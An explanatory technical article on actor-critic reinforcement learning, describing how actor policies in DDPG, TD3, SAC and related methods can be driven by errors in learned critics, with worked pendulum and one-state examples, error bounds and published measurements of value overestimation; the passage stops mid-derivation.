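# How Actor Policies Exploit Errors in Learned Critics

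## How an actor learns from a critic

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a numerical reward. Actor-critic methods do this with two neural networks. The actor picks an action in each situation, and the critic estimates how much reward that action will bring in the long run. Training adjusts the actor to pick actions with higher estimates. These methods suit control problems in which an action is a continuous quantity, such as the torque at a robot's joint.

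The critic learns from limited experience, so some of its scores are wrong. Training pushes the actor towards whatever the critic scores highly, including actions that score highly only because the critic overrates them. The amount of harm depends on how the two networks train each other. The deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) algorithm is a simple example of this arrangement.

### States, actions and values

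*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) introduced DDPG and ran it on more than 20 simulated physics tasks. In one of the simplest, the pendulum swing-up, the program uses a motor at the pivot to swing a hanging pendulum upright and keep it there. At each time step, the program reads the state $s$ (the pendulum's angle and speed) and sends the motor an action $a$ (a torque). It receives a reward $r$ that is higher when the pendulum is closer to upright and slightly lower when the motor applies more torque. The pendulum moves to a new state $s'$, and the cycle repeats.

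The program should care about later rewards too, though somewhat less. The return is the sum of all rewards from time $t$ onwards, each shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting in the DDPG experiments, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

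A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The true action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Suppose the pendulum is partway up one side and the motor is too weak to lift it straight to the top. Driving it back down loses reward at once but builds the momentum to carry it over the top on the other side. That torque can therefore have a higher true action value than pushing the pendulum upward, but only if the policy goes on to use the momentum. Under a policy that switches the motor off after the first push, the same torque is worth much less. Because $Q^\pi$ depends on the policy, a critic that estimates it has to keep learning for as long as the actor keeps changing.

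### Training the critic

The critic is a network $Q_w(s,a)$ with parameters $w$. The obvious way to train it is to let an episode run to its end, add up the discounted rewards and fit the network to the total. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, notes that this approach is often much less efficient than learning from single steps, although it avoids some instabilities. DDPG learns from single steps, by temporal-difference learning. The method starts from the Bellman equation, which for a deterministic policy reads

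$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\,\right].$$

In words, the value of a torque now is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the torque that the policy will pick next. Nobody knows $Q^\pi$, so the algorithm puts the critic in its place on the right-hand side. That gives a training target,

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_w(s', \pi(s')),$$

and gradient descent on the squared difference $(Q_w(s,a) - y)^2$ moves the critic towards it, with $y$ treated as a constant. Bootstrapping is the usual name for this: training an estimate towards a target that contains the estimate itself.

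Suppose the critic outputs 40 for the torque that the motor applied, the reward is 0.2, and the critic outputs 42 for the policy's torque in the next state. The target is $0.2 + 0.99 \times 42 = 41.78$, so the update raises the critic's value from 40 towards 41.78. Only 0.2 of the target came from the pendulum, and the other 41.58 came from the critic.

Murphy describes how learning can diverge when it combines three ingredients, which researchers call the deadly triad: a function approximator such as a neural network, bootstrapping, and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. In a classic counterexample by Baird, there are seven states and every reward is zero, so the correct value is zero everywhere. The approximator can represent that exactly, but temporal-difference learning still drives its parameters to infinity. DDPG has all three ingredients, and it relies on two techniques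 from the deep Q-network (DQN), an earlier algorithm that learned to play Atari games.

The first device is a replay buffer, a store of past transitions $(s, a, r, s')$. Lillicrap and colleagues kept up to a million of them and, on tasks with simple state readings, drew a random batch of 64 for each update. Random draws break up the runs of nearly identical transitions that come from successive moments of a swing. The buffer also lets the algorithm use each transition many times. Transitions produced by an older policy stay usable because the target takes only $r$ and $s'$ from the record, and the policy computes the next action anew.

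The second device is the target network. If one network supplies both the prediction and the target, every update to the prediction also shifts the target. DDPG therefore keeps a slow copy of the critic, $Q_{w'}$, and a slow copy of the actor, and computes $y$ from these copies alone. After each update they move a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the networks in training:

$$w' \leftarrow \tau w + (1-\tau)\, w'.$$

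With $\tau = 0.001$, a target network needs about 700 updates to close half the gap to the network it copies, if that network stays fixed. Information about rewards therefore spreads more slowly through the critic's values, but Lillicrap and colleagues found this trade-off well worthwhile. They scored each task so that random actions get 0 and a planner with full access to the physics gets 1. On the pendulum, DDPG averaged 0.946 over five runs. An older version with a replay buffer but no target networks averaged only 0.099, though its best run reached 0.951, so it could solve the task but not reliably. On one easy reaching task, the older version did slightly better than DDPG (1.010 against 0.981).

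### Replacing the maximum with an actor

DQN has no actor. It builds on Q-learning, where the policy is to take the action with the highest value, and the target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. For a joystick with a handful of positions, the maximum is easy to find by computing the value of every action.

A torque can take any value in a range. For a single motor one could try a hundred evenly spaced torques and lose little, so the pendulum alone would hardly justify an actor. An arm does. Lillicrap and colleagues give the example of seven joints with only three settings each, which already makes $3^7 = 2187$ combinations. With eleven settings per joint there are more than 19 million, and a grid that coarse may still be useless for fine work. A numerical search over actions avoids the grid, but the algorithm would need one at every time step and another for each of the 64 transitions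 in a batch. They judged this too slow for large networks. (Some methods do search, or use best-of-N selection, which draws several candidate actions and keeps the one that the critic scores highest.)

The actor avoids the search for the action that maximizes $Q$. It is a second network, $\pi_\theta(s)$, with parameters $\theta$, that outputs an action in a single pass. Training moves its output towards actions with higher critic values, and $Q(s', \pi_\theta(s'))$ replaces the maximum in the target. This is only an approximation, because each update moves the actor's current action a small step towards higher $Q$, and nothing guarantees that it reaches the maximum or stays near it as the critic changes.

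### The deterministic policy gradient

Moving uphill on the critic sounds like a heuristic. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that with the true action value in place of the critic it is exactly gradient ascent on the policy's performance. Write $J(\theta)$ for the expected return of the policy from its starting states. Under mild smoothness conditions,

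$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^\pi}\left[\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)\big|_{a = \pi_\theta(s)} \right],$$

where $\rho^\pi$ weights states by how often the policy visits them, with later visits discounted.

The expression inside the brackets is an application of the chain rule. The factor on the right is the action-gradient, the slope of the value with respect to the action, taken at the action the actor currently outputs. For the pendulum it is one number, and if that number is positive, a little more torque would raise the return. For the seven-joint arm it is seven numbers, one per joint. The factor on the left, the actor's Jacobian, is how much each component of the actor's output changes with each of its parameters. The action-gradient gives the direction to move the action, and the Jacobian converts that direction into changes to the parameters.

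A one-parameter example shows the arithmetic. Let the actor be $\pi_\theta(s) = \theta s$ with $\theta = 1$. In state $s = 0.5$, its torque is 0.5. If the critic's value near that torque is $10 - (a - 0.8)^2$, the slope at 0.5 is 0.6, the actor's Jacobian is 0.5, and their product is 0.3. A step of size 0.1 raises $\theta$ to 1.03 and the torque to 0.515, slightly nearer the peak at 0.8. The update would be the same if the 10 were 1,000, because it depends on the curve's slope and not its height.

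The theorem shows that the chain rule is enough. This is surprising, because changing the policy also changes which states the pendulum passes through, yet the gradient needs no correction for that. The gradient also averages only over states, whereas the standard gradient for a stochastic policy averages over both states and actions, and so may need more samples when actions have many dimensions.

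The algorithm departs from the theorem in two ways. First, it draws states from a replay buffer filled by older, noisier policies, and the version of the formula for such data omits a term that is hard to estimate. Second, and more seriously, it uses $\nabla_a Q_w$ in place of the theorem's $\nabla_a Q^\pi$, because it has only the learned critic. Silver and colleagues warned that following the resulting gradient might not increase the expected return. They also identified a class of "compatible" critics, of a restricted linear form, for which the substitution doesn't change the gradient. DDPG's critic is an ordinary neural network, so it has no such guarantee.

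### One iteration of DDPG

Put together, a single time step of training on the pendulum runs as follows, with the settings that Lillicrap and colleagues used.

1. The actor outputs a torque for the current state, and the program adds random noise to it, since a deterministic policy would otherwise never try anything else. The noise drifts smoothly from step to step, which explores better in systems with momentum.
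2. The motor applies the torque. The program records the reward and the new state and adds the transition to the buffer.
3. The program draws 64 transitions $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)$ at random from the buffer.
4. For each one it computes the target $y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_{w'}(s'_i, \pi_{\theta'}(s'_i))$ from the two slow copies.
5. One gradient step, with a learning rate of 0.001, moves the critic's values $Q_w(s_i, a_i)$ towards the targets.
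6. For the same 64 states the actor outputs its present torques $\pi_\theta(s_i)$. The program takes the critic's slope at each of them, multiplies by the Jacobian, averages, and takes one step uphill, with a learning rate of 0.0001.
7. Both slow copies move 0.1% of the way towards the networks in training.

Step 5 trains the critic at $a_i$, a torque that the motor applied, but step 6 updates the actor using the critic's slope at $\pi_\theta(s_i)$, a torque that the motor may never have applied in that state. Step 6 takes little code. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes joining the two networks end to end and backpropagating the loss $-Q(s, \pi(s))$ through both, while updating only the actor.

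After training, Lillicrap and colleagues compared the critic's values with the returns the policy earned. The two agreed well on the pendulum, but the values were less accurate on harder tasks, even though the policies were often still competent. DDPG remains in use. The same equations, with $\tau = 0.005$, appear in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a study of a simulated underwater robot that follows pipelines. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, DDPG's best-known successor, which is designed to limit the effects of critic error.

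### Other actors, and learning without new data

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm, SAC, that trains a stochastic actor, which computes its action from the state and a random noise vector. With the noise held fixed, the action is a smooth function of the actor's parameters, so the actor can learn from the critic's slope as in DDPG. SAC also rewards the policy for staying random. The training loop has changed little since. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) still alternates critic and actor updates, though it periodically copies the critic's weights into the target network instead of blending them in gradually.

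More elaborate actors, such as diffusion and flow policies, start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. In flow matching, a network learns a velocity field that carries noise to the desired distribution (*Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics*, 2025). These policies can represent several quite different good actions in one state, such as swinging left or right. However, the critic's gradient has to pass back through every refinement step, which often makes training unstable, according to *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026). *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) avoids this by training its flow policy only to imitate the actions in a dataset. A separate one-step actor is trained to maximize the critic's value, with a penalty for straying from the flow policy's output.

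*Flow Q-Learning* addresses offline reinforcement learning, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines as learning from a fixed dataset without collecting more data. This is attractive where trial and error would be slow or dangerous. However, when the critic overrates a torque, the program cannot apply that torque and observe the result.

### Where the actor's action enters

In all of these algorithms the actor's own choice enters the training at two places. In DDPG's notation they are

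$$\text{the actor's update, which climbs } \; Q_w(s, \pi_\theta(s)),$$

$$\text{and the critic's target, } \; y = r + \gamma\, Q_{w'}(s', \pi_{\theta'}(s')).$$

The actor's update follows the critic's gradient at the action the actor chooses, and the critic's target includes the critic's value for the action the actor chooses in the next state. SAC does the same with sampled actions, and the pseudocode for Flow Q-Learning in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the one-step actor's output in both places. The replay buffer may contain neither action, since it holds only actions that earlier policies took. If the target critic's value is 5 too high at $\pi_{\theta'}(s')$ and the discount factor is 0.99, the target for the previous state and action is 4.95 too high, even though the recorded reward and next state are correct.

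## What it means for a policy to exploit a critic

DDPG's actor follows only the critic's slope with respect to the action, so the critic's error affects the actor only if it varies between actions. A critic that is 5 too high at every action gives the actor the same updates as a correct one. If the critic is 5 too high around one torque and correct everywhere else, the actor may settle on that torque.

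### How much a wrong critic can cost

Fix a state $s$ and a policy $\pi$. The critic error at action $a$ is the critic's value minus the true action value, $e(a) = Q_w(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest true action value and $b$ the action with the highest critic value, and suppose the actor has found $b$. Then

$$Q_w(s,b) \ge Q_w(s,a^*) \quad \text{(because } b \text{ maximizes the critic)},$$

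$$Q^\pi(s,b) + e(b) \ge Q^\pi(s,a^*) + e(a^*) \quad \text{(by the definition of } e),$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a^*) - Q^\pi(s,b) \le e(b) - e(a^*) \quad \text{(by rearranging)}.$$

The left side of the last line is the true value the actor gives up by taking $b$ instead of $a^*$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. If the error is the same at every action, the right side is zero and so is the loss. If the error is at most $\epsilon$ in either direction, the loss is at most $2\epsilon$. The worst case is a critic that overrates $b$ by $\epsilon$ and underrates $a^*$ by $\epsilon$, so underrating a good action can do as much damage as overrating a bad one.

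van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, made the same point about Q-learning: if all values are too high by the same amount, the ranking of the actions survives. They added that real errors differ between states and actions. An offset that is constant within each state but differs between states can still do harm, because bootstrapping carries it back into the value of whichever action leads to the overrated state.

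Some evidence suggests that a critic can be far off and still train a good actor. In *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning*, Roditis, Filntisis and Maragos (2026) compared the critics' estimates from five methods with measured returns on four simulated walking and hopping tasks. Their own variant of SAC had the largest average gap between the two on three of the tasks. It still earned the highest return on one of those three and the second highest on another, though several methods with smaller gaps did better on the third. They mention a constant offset as one possible explanation, but they did not check whether their critic's error was constant across actions.

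### A critic with one bump

An example with a single state and a single number as the action makes the bound concrete. Let the action lie between −1 and 1 and let its true value be $1 - a^2$, so the best action is 0 and is worth 1. The critic is correct except for a narrow bump of height 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05, centred at 0.6:

$$Q_w(a) = 1 - a^2 + 0.5\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-0.6)^2}{2 \times 0.05^2}\right).$$

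| Action | True value | Critic's value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.818 | 0.068 |
| 0.594 | 0.647 | 1.144 | 0.496 |
| 0.8 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.000 |

The critic's value is highest at an action of about 0.594, just below the centre of the bump, because the true value falls as the action grows. The critic's value there is about 1.14, while the true value is about 0.65. An actor that chooses this action loses 0.353, which is within the bound of 0.496.

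Whether gradient ascent ends up there depends on where it starts. At 0.2 the bump contributes practically nothing, the critic's slope is −0.4, and ascent moves down to the true optimum at 0. At 0.8 the slope is −1.6, so ascent sets off in the same direction, but the bump is in the way. Below 0.594 the critic's slope turns positive and pushes the action back up, so ascent with small steps stops at the bump. The dividing line is at about 0.471, where the critic has a shallow dip. If the starting action is uniformly random, the actor ends on the bump about a quarter of the time. (Large steps can clear it. With a step size of 0.1, ascent from 0.8 goes to 0.64, then jumps to −0.06 and converges to 0.)

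When an actor moves from one action to another, the critic's value changes by the change in true value plus the change in error. An actor exploits a critic when it moves to an action because the critic's error is larger there, not because the action's true value is higher. In a pure case, ascent from 0.5 moves the actor to 0.594. The critic's value rises by 0.326 even though the true value falls by 0.103, because the error grows by 0.429. The word "exploit" doesn't imply intent here, since the actor receives a single slope that doesn't separate true value from error.

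Ascent from 0.8 raises the true value from 0.36 to 0.65, but the actor then gets stuck at the bump and never gains the remaining 0.35. Returns that rise during training therefore don't rule out exploitation.

### Overestimation, noise and weak actors

Overestimation is a positive critic error, usually averaged over the actions that the policy chooses. If the critic has the same positive error for every action, it overestimates, but the policy does not exploit the error. An actor can also choose an action purely because of its error without losing any true value, as happens when all the actions are equally good. van Hasselt and colleagues studied this case with $m$ actions, where the errors in the estimates average zero across the actions but have a mean square of $C > 0$. They proved that the highest estimate is then too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. If the errors are instead independent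 and uniform between −1 and 1, the highest of ten estimates is too high by 0.82 on average.

A critic can also lead the actor to a worse action without overestimating any action. Subtracting 0.6 from the bumpy critic everywhere makes it underestimate every action by at least 0.1. Its slopes don't change, so ascent from 0.8 still stops at 0.594 and still loses 0.353. The critic's value there is now 0.54 against a true value of 0.65, so anyone who checked only the average error at the actor's choice would find mild underestimation.

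A deliberately pessimistic critic can rank a worse action above a better one. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two actions with true returns of 1 and 2 and a critic that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. If the better action is more uncertain, its larger penalty can give it the lower value. For example, penalties of 0.2 and 1.5 leave values of 0.8 and 0.5.

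*Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (Dimitrov and Spigler, 2026) may contain an example of a policy exploiting its critics, in a simulation of drug dosing for a tumour. Dimitrov and Spigler trained a network to imitate a hand-built controller, and it cured the simulated patient in all 30 test runs. After further training with SAC, it never cured the patient. SAC here used the minimum of two critics, a common remedy for overestimation. Dimitrov and Spigler followed the controller's curative course and computed that minimum in each state for both the controller's dose and the retrained policy's dose. The retrained policy's dose had the higher value in 96% of states. The gap was largest in the maintenance phase, where the dose has to be precise.

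They say this is consistent with the critic driving the collapse but does not prove it. They also did not measure returns for the two doses. The true action value of a curative dose depends on the retrained policy choosing the later doses, and one correct dose may be worth little if the later ones are wrong. Some of the critic's rankings may therefore have been right.

Random noise affects the actor differently from a lasting error. If the bump moved to a new random place before every actor update, it would push the actor up about as often as down, and with small steps the pushes would mostly cancel. A bump that stays put pushes the same way every time. Noise does cause a systematic error when the algorithm takes a new maximum over the noisy values at each update. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) added zero-mean noise to the critic's values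 while computing training targets. When the target used a maximum over next actions, the learned values settled above the optimal ones. A target that averages over actions the policy picks independently of the noise doesn't have this upward push. An actor that changes slowly is between these two cases, because it can't follow noise that differs at every update but can follow an error that lasts for thousands of updates.

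An actor may also simply fail to reach the critic's maximum. If training stops with the action at 0.9, the actor loses 0.81, although the critic is almost exactly right there. More training would help this actor at first, whereas it makes the actor that starts at 0.5 worse. For an actor at any action $c$ whose critic value is $\delta$ below the critic's maximum, the same three lines of algebra give

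$$Q^\pi(s,a^*) - Q^\pi(s,c) \le e(c) - e(a^*) + \delta,$$

which separates the part due to the critic from the part due to incomplete optimization. Falling short is not always bad. The actor that starts at 0.2 never reaches the critic's maximum, and it is better off for that.

*OGPO* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the two causes. OGPO is a method for training generative robot policies against a critic. Its developers gave the actor and the critic each either state readings or camera images, and tested all four combinations. Training worked whenever the critic had state readings, even if the actor had only images, and failed whenever the critic had images, so a weak actor wasn't the cause. The developers suspect that image-based critics are less accurate and therefore easier to exploit. That is plausible, but training would also have failed if the critic's values were merely uninformative.

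### Why an actor update tends to cause overestimation

In Q-learning, maximizing leads directly to overestimation because the target contains a maximum. DDPG takes only small gradient steps, but Fujimoto and colleagues argued in 2018 that these also produce overestimation under certain assumptions.

They compare two updates from the same policy $\pi$. One follows the critic's gradient, as DDPG does, and gives a policy $\pi_{\text{approx}}$. The other follows the gradient of the true action value, which nobody has, and gives $\pi_{\text{true}}$. The argument is a chain of three inequalities, averaged over states:

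$$\mathbb{E}[Q_w(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q_w(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))].$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a small step along the critic's gradient raises the critic's value at least as much as any other step of the same length. The right-hand inequality holds for the same reason, with the true value in place of the critic. The middle inequality is an assumption that the critic does not, on average, underestimate the value of the truly improved policy. Together, the three inequalities show that the critic overestimates, on average, the value of the policy that the actor's update produces.

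In the bump example, suppose the actor starts at 0.5 and takes a step of length 0.02. Following the critic's gradient takes it to 0.52, while following the true gradient would take it to 0.48. The four values in the chain are 0.869, 0.798, 0.770 and 0.730. The step along the critic's gradient roughly doubles the overestimate at the actor's action, from 0.068 to 0.139.

The two steps have equal length because Fujimoto and colleagues normalize both gradients. DDPG does not, and its optimizer, Adam, rescales the step for each parameter separately. With raw gradients, the left-hand inequality can fail. If the true value has a slope of 1 and the critic has a slope of 0.1 in the same direction, the true gradient takes a step ten times as long and raises even the critic's value by more. For unnormalized gradients, Fujimoto and colleagues give a second proof with a stricter condition, which requires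 the critic to be exactly right, on average over states, along the path from the old policy towards the truly improved one. A trained network is unlikely to meet this condition exactly.

The step also has to be small, because a gradient only gives the steepest direction nearby. In the example, a step of length 0.2 from 0.5 takes the actor over the bump to 0.7, where the critic's value is 0.578. A step of the same length along the true gradient reaches 0.3, where the critic's value is 0.910, so the left-hand inequality fails. The proof shows that a small enough step exists, but not how to calculate its size for a neural network.

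The assumption that the critic is not too low is the most fragile, because later algorithms are designed to violate it. Subtracting 0.6 from the bumpy critic lowers the first two values in the chain to 0.269 and 0.198, while the true values stay at 0.770 and 0.730, and the conclusion is false. The actor still takes the same step to 0.52.

Part of the argument survives, though. The left-hand and right-hand inequalities together imply

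$$\mathbb{E}[e(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[e(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))],$$

whatever the sign of the average error. The error is at least as large at the policy that the critic's gradient produces as at the one the true gradient would have produced. This is the same difference in error that limits the loss in the first bound, and it is a better description of exploitation than overestimation is.

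### Measurements of the gap

Fujimoto and colleagues also tested whether DDPG overestimates values in practice. They trained it for a million steps on each of two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. During training, they compared the critic's average value over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes of the current policy, starting from states in the replay buffer. The critic's values were clearly too high on both tasks.

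Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, repeated the 2018 measurement of the gap on newer versions of the same two tasks, and also measured it on a simulated four-legged robot (Ant) and a running one (HalfCheetah). They tested DDPG and TD3, which uses the lower of two critics' value estimates. They trained for a million steps with five random seeds and averaged the last ten evaluations.

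| Task | DDPG bias | TD3 bias | DDPG return | TD3 return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | +315 | −23 | 1,712 | 3,197 |
| Walker2d | +391 | −82 | 2,063 | 4,360 |
| Ant | +428 | −187 | 641 | 3,811 |
| HalfCheetah | +102 | −238 | 9,958 | 10,105 |

The returns are episode totals, but a critic estimates discounted returns, so the columns are on different scales. On Hopper, TD3 earned about 3.2 per step over 1,000 steps. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, a policy that good has a discounted value of about 320, which is about the size of DDPG's average overestimate on Hopper.

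TD3's negative numbers matter for the 2018 argument. Nobody can compute the truly improved policy, but a critic that is 187 too low at the current policy is probably also too low one small step away. In other recent measurements, pessimistic critics also rarely overestimated. Roditis and colleagues found that SAC, TD3 and a further SAC variant almost never overestimated on Hopper, although SAC did so more often on Ant. The comparison is inexact for SAC because its critic counts the reward for randomness and the measured returns don't. In *Hybrid TD3* (2026), which covers simulated robot-arm tasks, a SAC baseline overestimated strongly when the simulation was heavily randomized, while the error of the paper's own TD3-based method stayed close to zero or slightly below.

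Two further results also suggest underestimation but are weaker than they look. Garbers (2026), in *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, found a negative average bias for TD3 on all four tasks he tried, from −13 to −227, but he used only two seeds per task and the policies had barely learned anything. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) reports that smaller actor networks lead to underestimation, based on critics' values being lower than with a full-sized actor on the same data. A weaker policy should have lower values, so without measured returns it is unclear how much of the difference is error.

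Measurements are cruder on real robots because nobody can restore a state exactly and try again. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares critic values with the returns of successful episodes in which a person stepped in to correct the robot. On the poor stretches of behaviour in those episodes, the baseline's critic values were too high on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11. After the proposed correction, they were too low on all five, and the error was larger than before on four. The human's help probably made the returns higher than the policy would have earned alone, so the baseline's true overestimates may be larger than those measured.

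Neither sign of the average error is reliably better for performance. On HalfCheetah, DDPG and TD3 earned nearly the same return with errors of opposite sign. One of Chen and colleagues' variants, with two actors and a less pessimistic target, had a bias of only −47 there and earned 12,137. In *Edge Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, Sinigaglia, Turcato and colleagues (2024) trained a single critic with a loss that penalizes errors in one direction more than the other, which let them favor either overestimation or underestimation. Favoring overestimation helped on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, and hurt on Ant, though they did not measure the resulting bias. The results may differ because overrated actions get tried more often and the extra exploration helps only on some tasks, a possibility Chen and colleagues also raise.

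All of these measurements estimate bias at the action the policy takes, but the loss bound depends on the difference between the critic's error at that action and its error at a better one. Researchers could measure this difference in a simulator by restoring the same state several times, taking a different action each time, and then following the same policy. Roditis and colleagues already restore simulator states to measure returns, but only for the action the policy takes.

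## Why accurate values can still give the actor a wrong direction

A deterministic actor learns only from the critic's slope with respect to the action, but the critic is trained to fit values. The temporal-difference loss has no term that compares slopes, so a critic can closely match every value and still give the actor a wrong direction.

To see this in the one-state example, keep the true value $1 - a^2$ but replace the bump with a fine ripple:

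$$Q_w(a) = 1 - a^2 + 0.01\sin(200a).$$

The critic's value is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by as much as 2 because the ripple's slope is $2\cos(200a)$. At $a = 0.5$, the critic's value is 0.745 against a true value of 0.750, but its slope is about +0.72 where the true slope is −1. Gradient ascent with small steps therefore raises the action until it reaches about 0.508, where the critic's slope is zero. This move lowers the true value by only 0.008, but moving down to 0 would have raised it by 0.25.

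This ripple would barely affect a search over all actions. The search would choose the action the critic values most, about 0.008, whose true value is less than 0.0001 below the optimum. But the ripple stops a gradient-following actor almost at once.

If every value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the difference between two values is off by at most $2\epsilon$, so the average slope between two actions a distance $d$ apart is off by at most $2\epsilon/d$. For the ripple, this bound is 0.2 at a distance of 0.1. The bound grows without limit as $d$ shrinks to zero, so accurate values don't limit the error in the slope at a single point.

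Trained critics are unlikely to contain a regular ripple, but their training data can't rule out something similar. Saglam and Kalogerias (2024), in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, point out that infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of values, with quite different slopes at those points. Balduzzi and Ghifary (2015), in *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies*, considered this problem particularly severe for networks built from rectifiers, which many critics use. These units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so the critic's surface consists of flat facets, and its slope jumps where they meet.

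### How far the policy gradient can be off

D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, put a bound on the damage that wrong slopes do to one actor update. Write $\widehat{\nabla}_\theta J$ for the policy gradient computed with the critic and $e(s,a)$ for the critic error. Then

$$\left\|\nabla_\theta J - \widehat{\nabla}_\theta J\right\| \le \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[\,\left\|\nabla_a e(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\right\|\,\right].$$

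The constant $L$ bounds how much the actor's output can change with its parameters, and the expectation weights states as in the deterministic policy gradient theorem.

Subtracting the deterministic policy gradient under the true action value from the one under the critic leaves only the slope of the critic's error with respect to the action, multiplied by the actor's Jacobian and averaged over visited states. The bound follows because the length of an average is at most the average length, and the Jacobian's size is at most $L$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the total weight on all visited states, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The true gradient contains the same factor, so it doesn't increase the relative error.

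The right-hand side doesn't depend on the size of $e$, so a constant offset does no harm. The bound also gives a test of the update's direction. If the error in the gradient is shorter than the true gradient, the update stays within 90 degrees of the true gradient, and a small enough step still raises the return. In the ripple example, the slope error at 0.5 is 1.72 and the true slope has size 1, so the test fails.

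The bound covers a single update at the policy's current actions. A critic with perfect slopes there may still have a bump a short distance away, so the bound can't be used to predict where a thousand updates will lead. It also assumes that states come from the current policy, whereas DDPG takes them from a replay buffer. The bound can also be very loose, because slope errors in different states may cancel when the update averages them.

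### Critics whose slope errors cancel

The compatible critics of Silver and colleagues rely on exactly this cancellation. Their theorem has two conditions. First, the critic's slope at the actor's action must be linear in the critic's parameters $w$, with the actor's Jacobian as coefficients:

$$\nabla_a Q_w(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)} = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)^\top w.$$

Second, $w$ must minimize the mean squared difference between this slope and the true one. At that minimum, the derivative of the mean squared difference with respect to $w$ is zero. Given the first condition, this derivative is, up to a factor of 2, the average of the slope error times the actor's Jacobian. That average is the error in the policy gradient, so the policy gradient is exact.

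Suppose the one-parameter actor $\pi_\theta(s) = \theta s$ visits two states equally often: $s = 0.5$, where the true slope is 0.6, and $s = 1$, where it is −0.2. The true gradient is the average of $0.5 \times 0.6$ and $1 \times (-0.2)$, which is 0.05. A compatible critic must have slope $sw$, and fitting the true slopes by least squares gives $w = 0.08$. The critic's slopes are then 0.04 and 0.08. Both are far from the true values, and the second has the wrong sign. But the average of $0.5 \times 0.04$ and $1 \times 0.08$ is also 0.05, so the actor gets the right update.

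DDPG's critic meets neither condition. Its slope is a nonlinear function of its weights and isn't built from the actor's Jacobian, and its training reduces errors in value rather than in slope. Silver and colleagues did build a compatible critic for a neural-network actor that controlled a simulated octopus arm, but the construction scales badly because the vector $w$ needs one entry for every parameter of the actor. The actor in one of Balduzzi and Ghifary's experiments has about 37,000 weights, so a compatible critic would need about 37,000 numbers to describe a slope with seven components. Such a critic is also linear in the action, so its values grow without bound as actions get larger. Silver and colleagues considered it useful only near the actor's current action.

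### Training the slope through a model

D'Oro and Jaśkowski proposed MAGE, an algorithm that keeps an ordinary deep critic but adds a term to its training loss for errors in the critic's slope with respect to the action. To estimate how a little more torque affects the pendulum's future rewards, MAGE needs a model of how torque changes the next state. For this it uses eight networks, each trained on recorded transitions to predict the next state.

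1. The algorithm draws a state $s$ from the replay buffer, and the actor outputs an action $a$.
2. One of the eight networks predicts the next state $\hat{s}$.
3. The algorithm computes the ordinary temporal-difference error, $\delta = r(s,a) + \gamma\,Q_{\bar{w}}(\hat{s}, \pi(\hat{s})) - Q_w(s,a)$, where $\bar{w}$ is a frozen copy of the critic's parameters.
4. It differentiates $\delta$ with respect to the action, backpropagating through the predicted next state.
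5. It changes $w$ to reduce $\|\nabla_a \delta\| + \lambda|\delta|$.

The derivative in step 4 is

$$\nabla_a \delta = \nabla_a r(s,a) + \gamma\,\nabla_a\, Q_{\bar{w}}(\hat{s}, \pi(\hat{s})) - \nabla_a Q_w(s,a).$$

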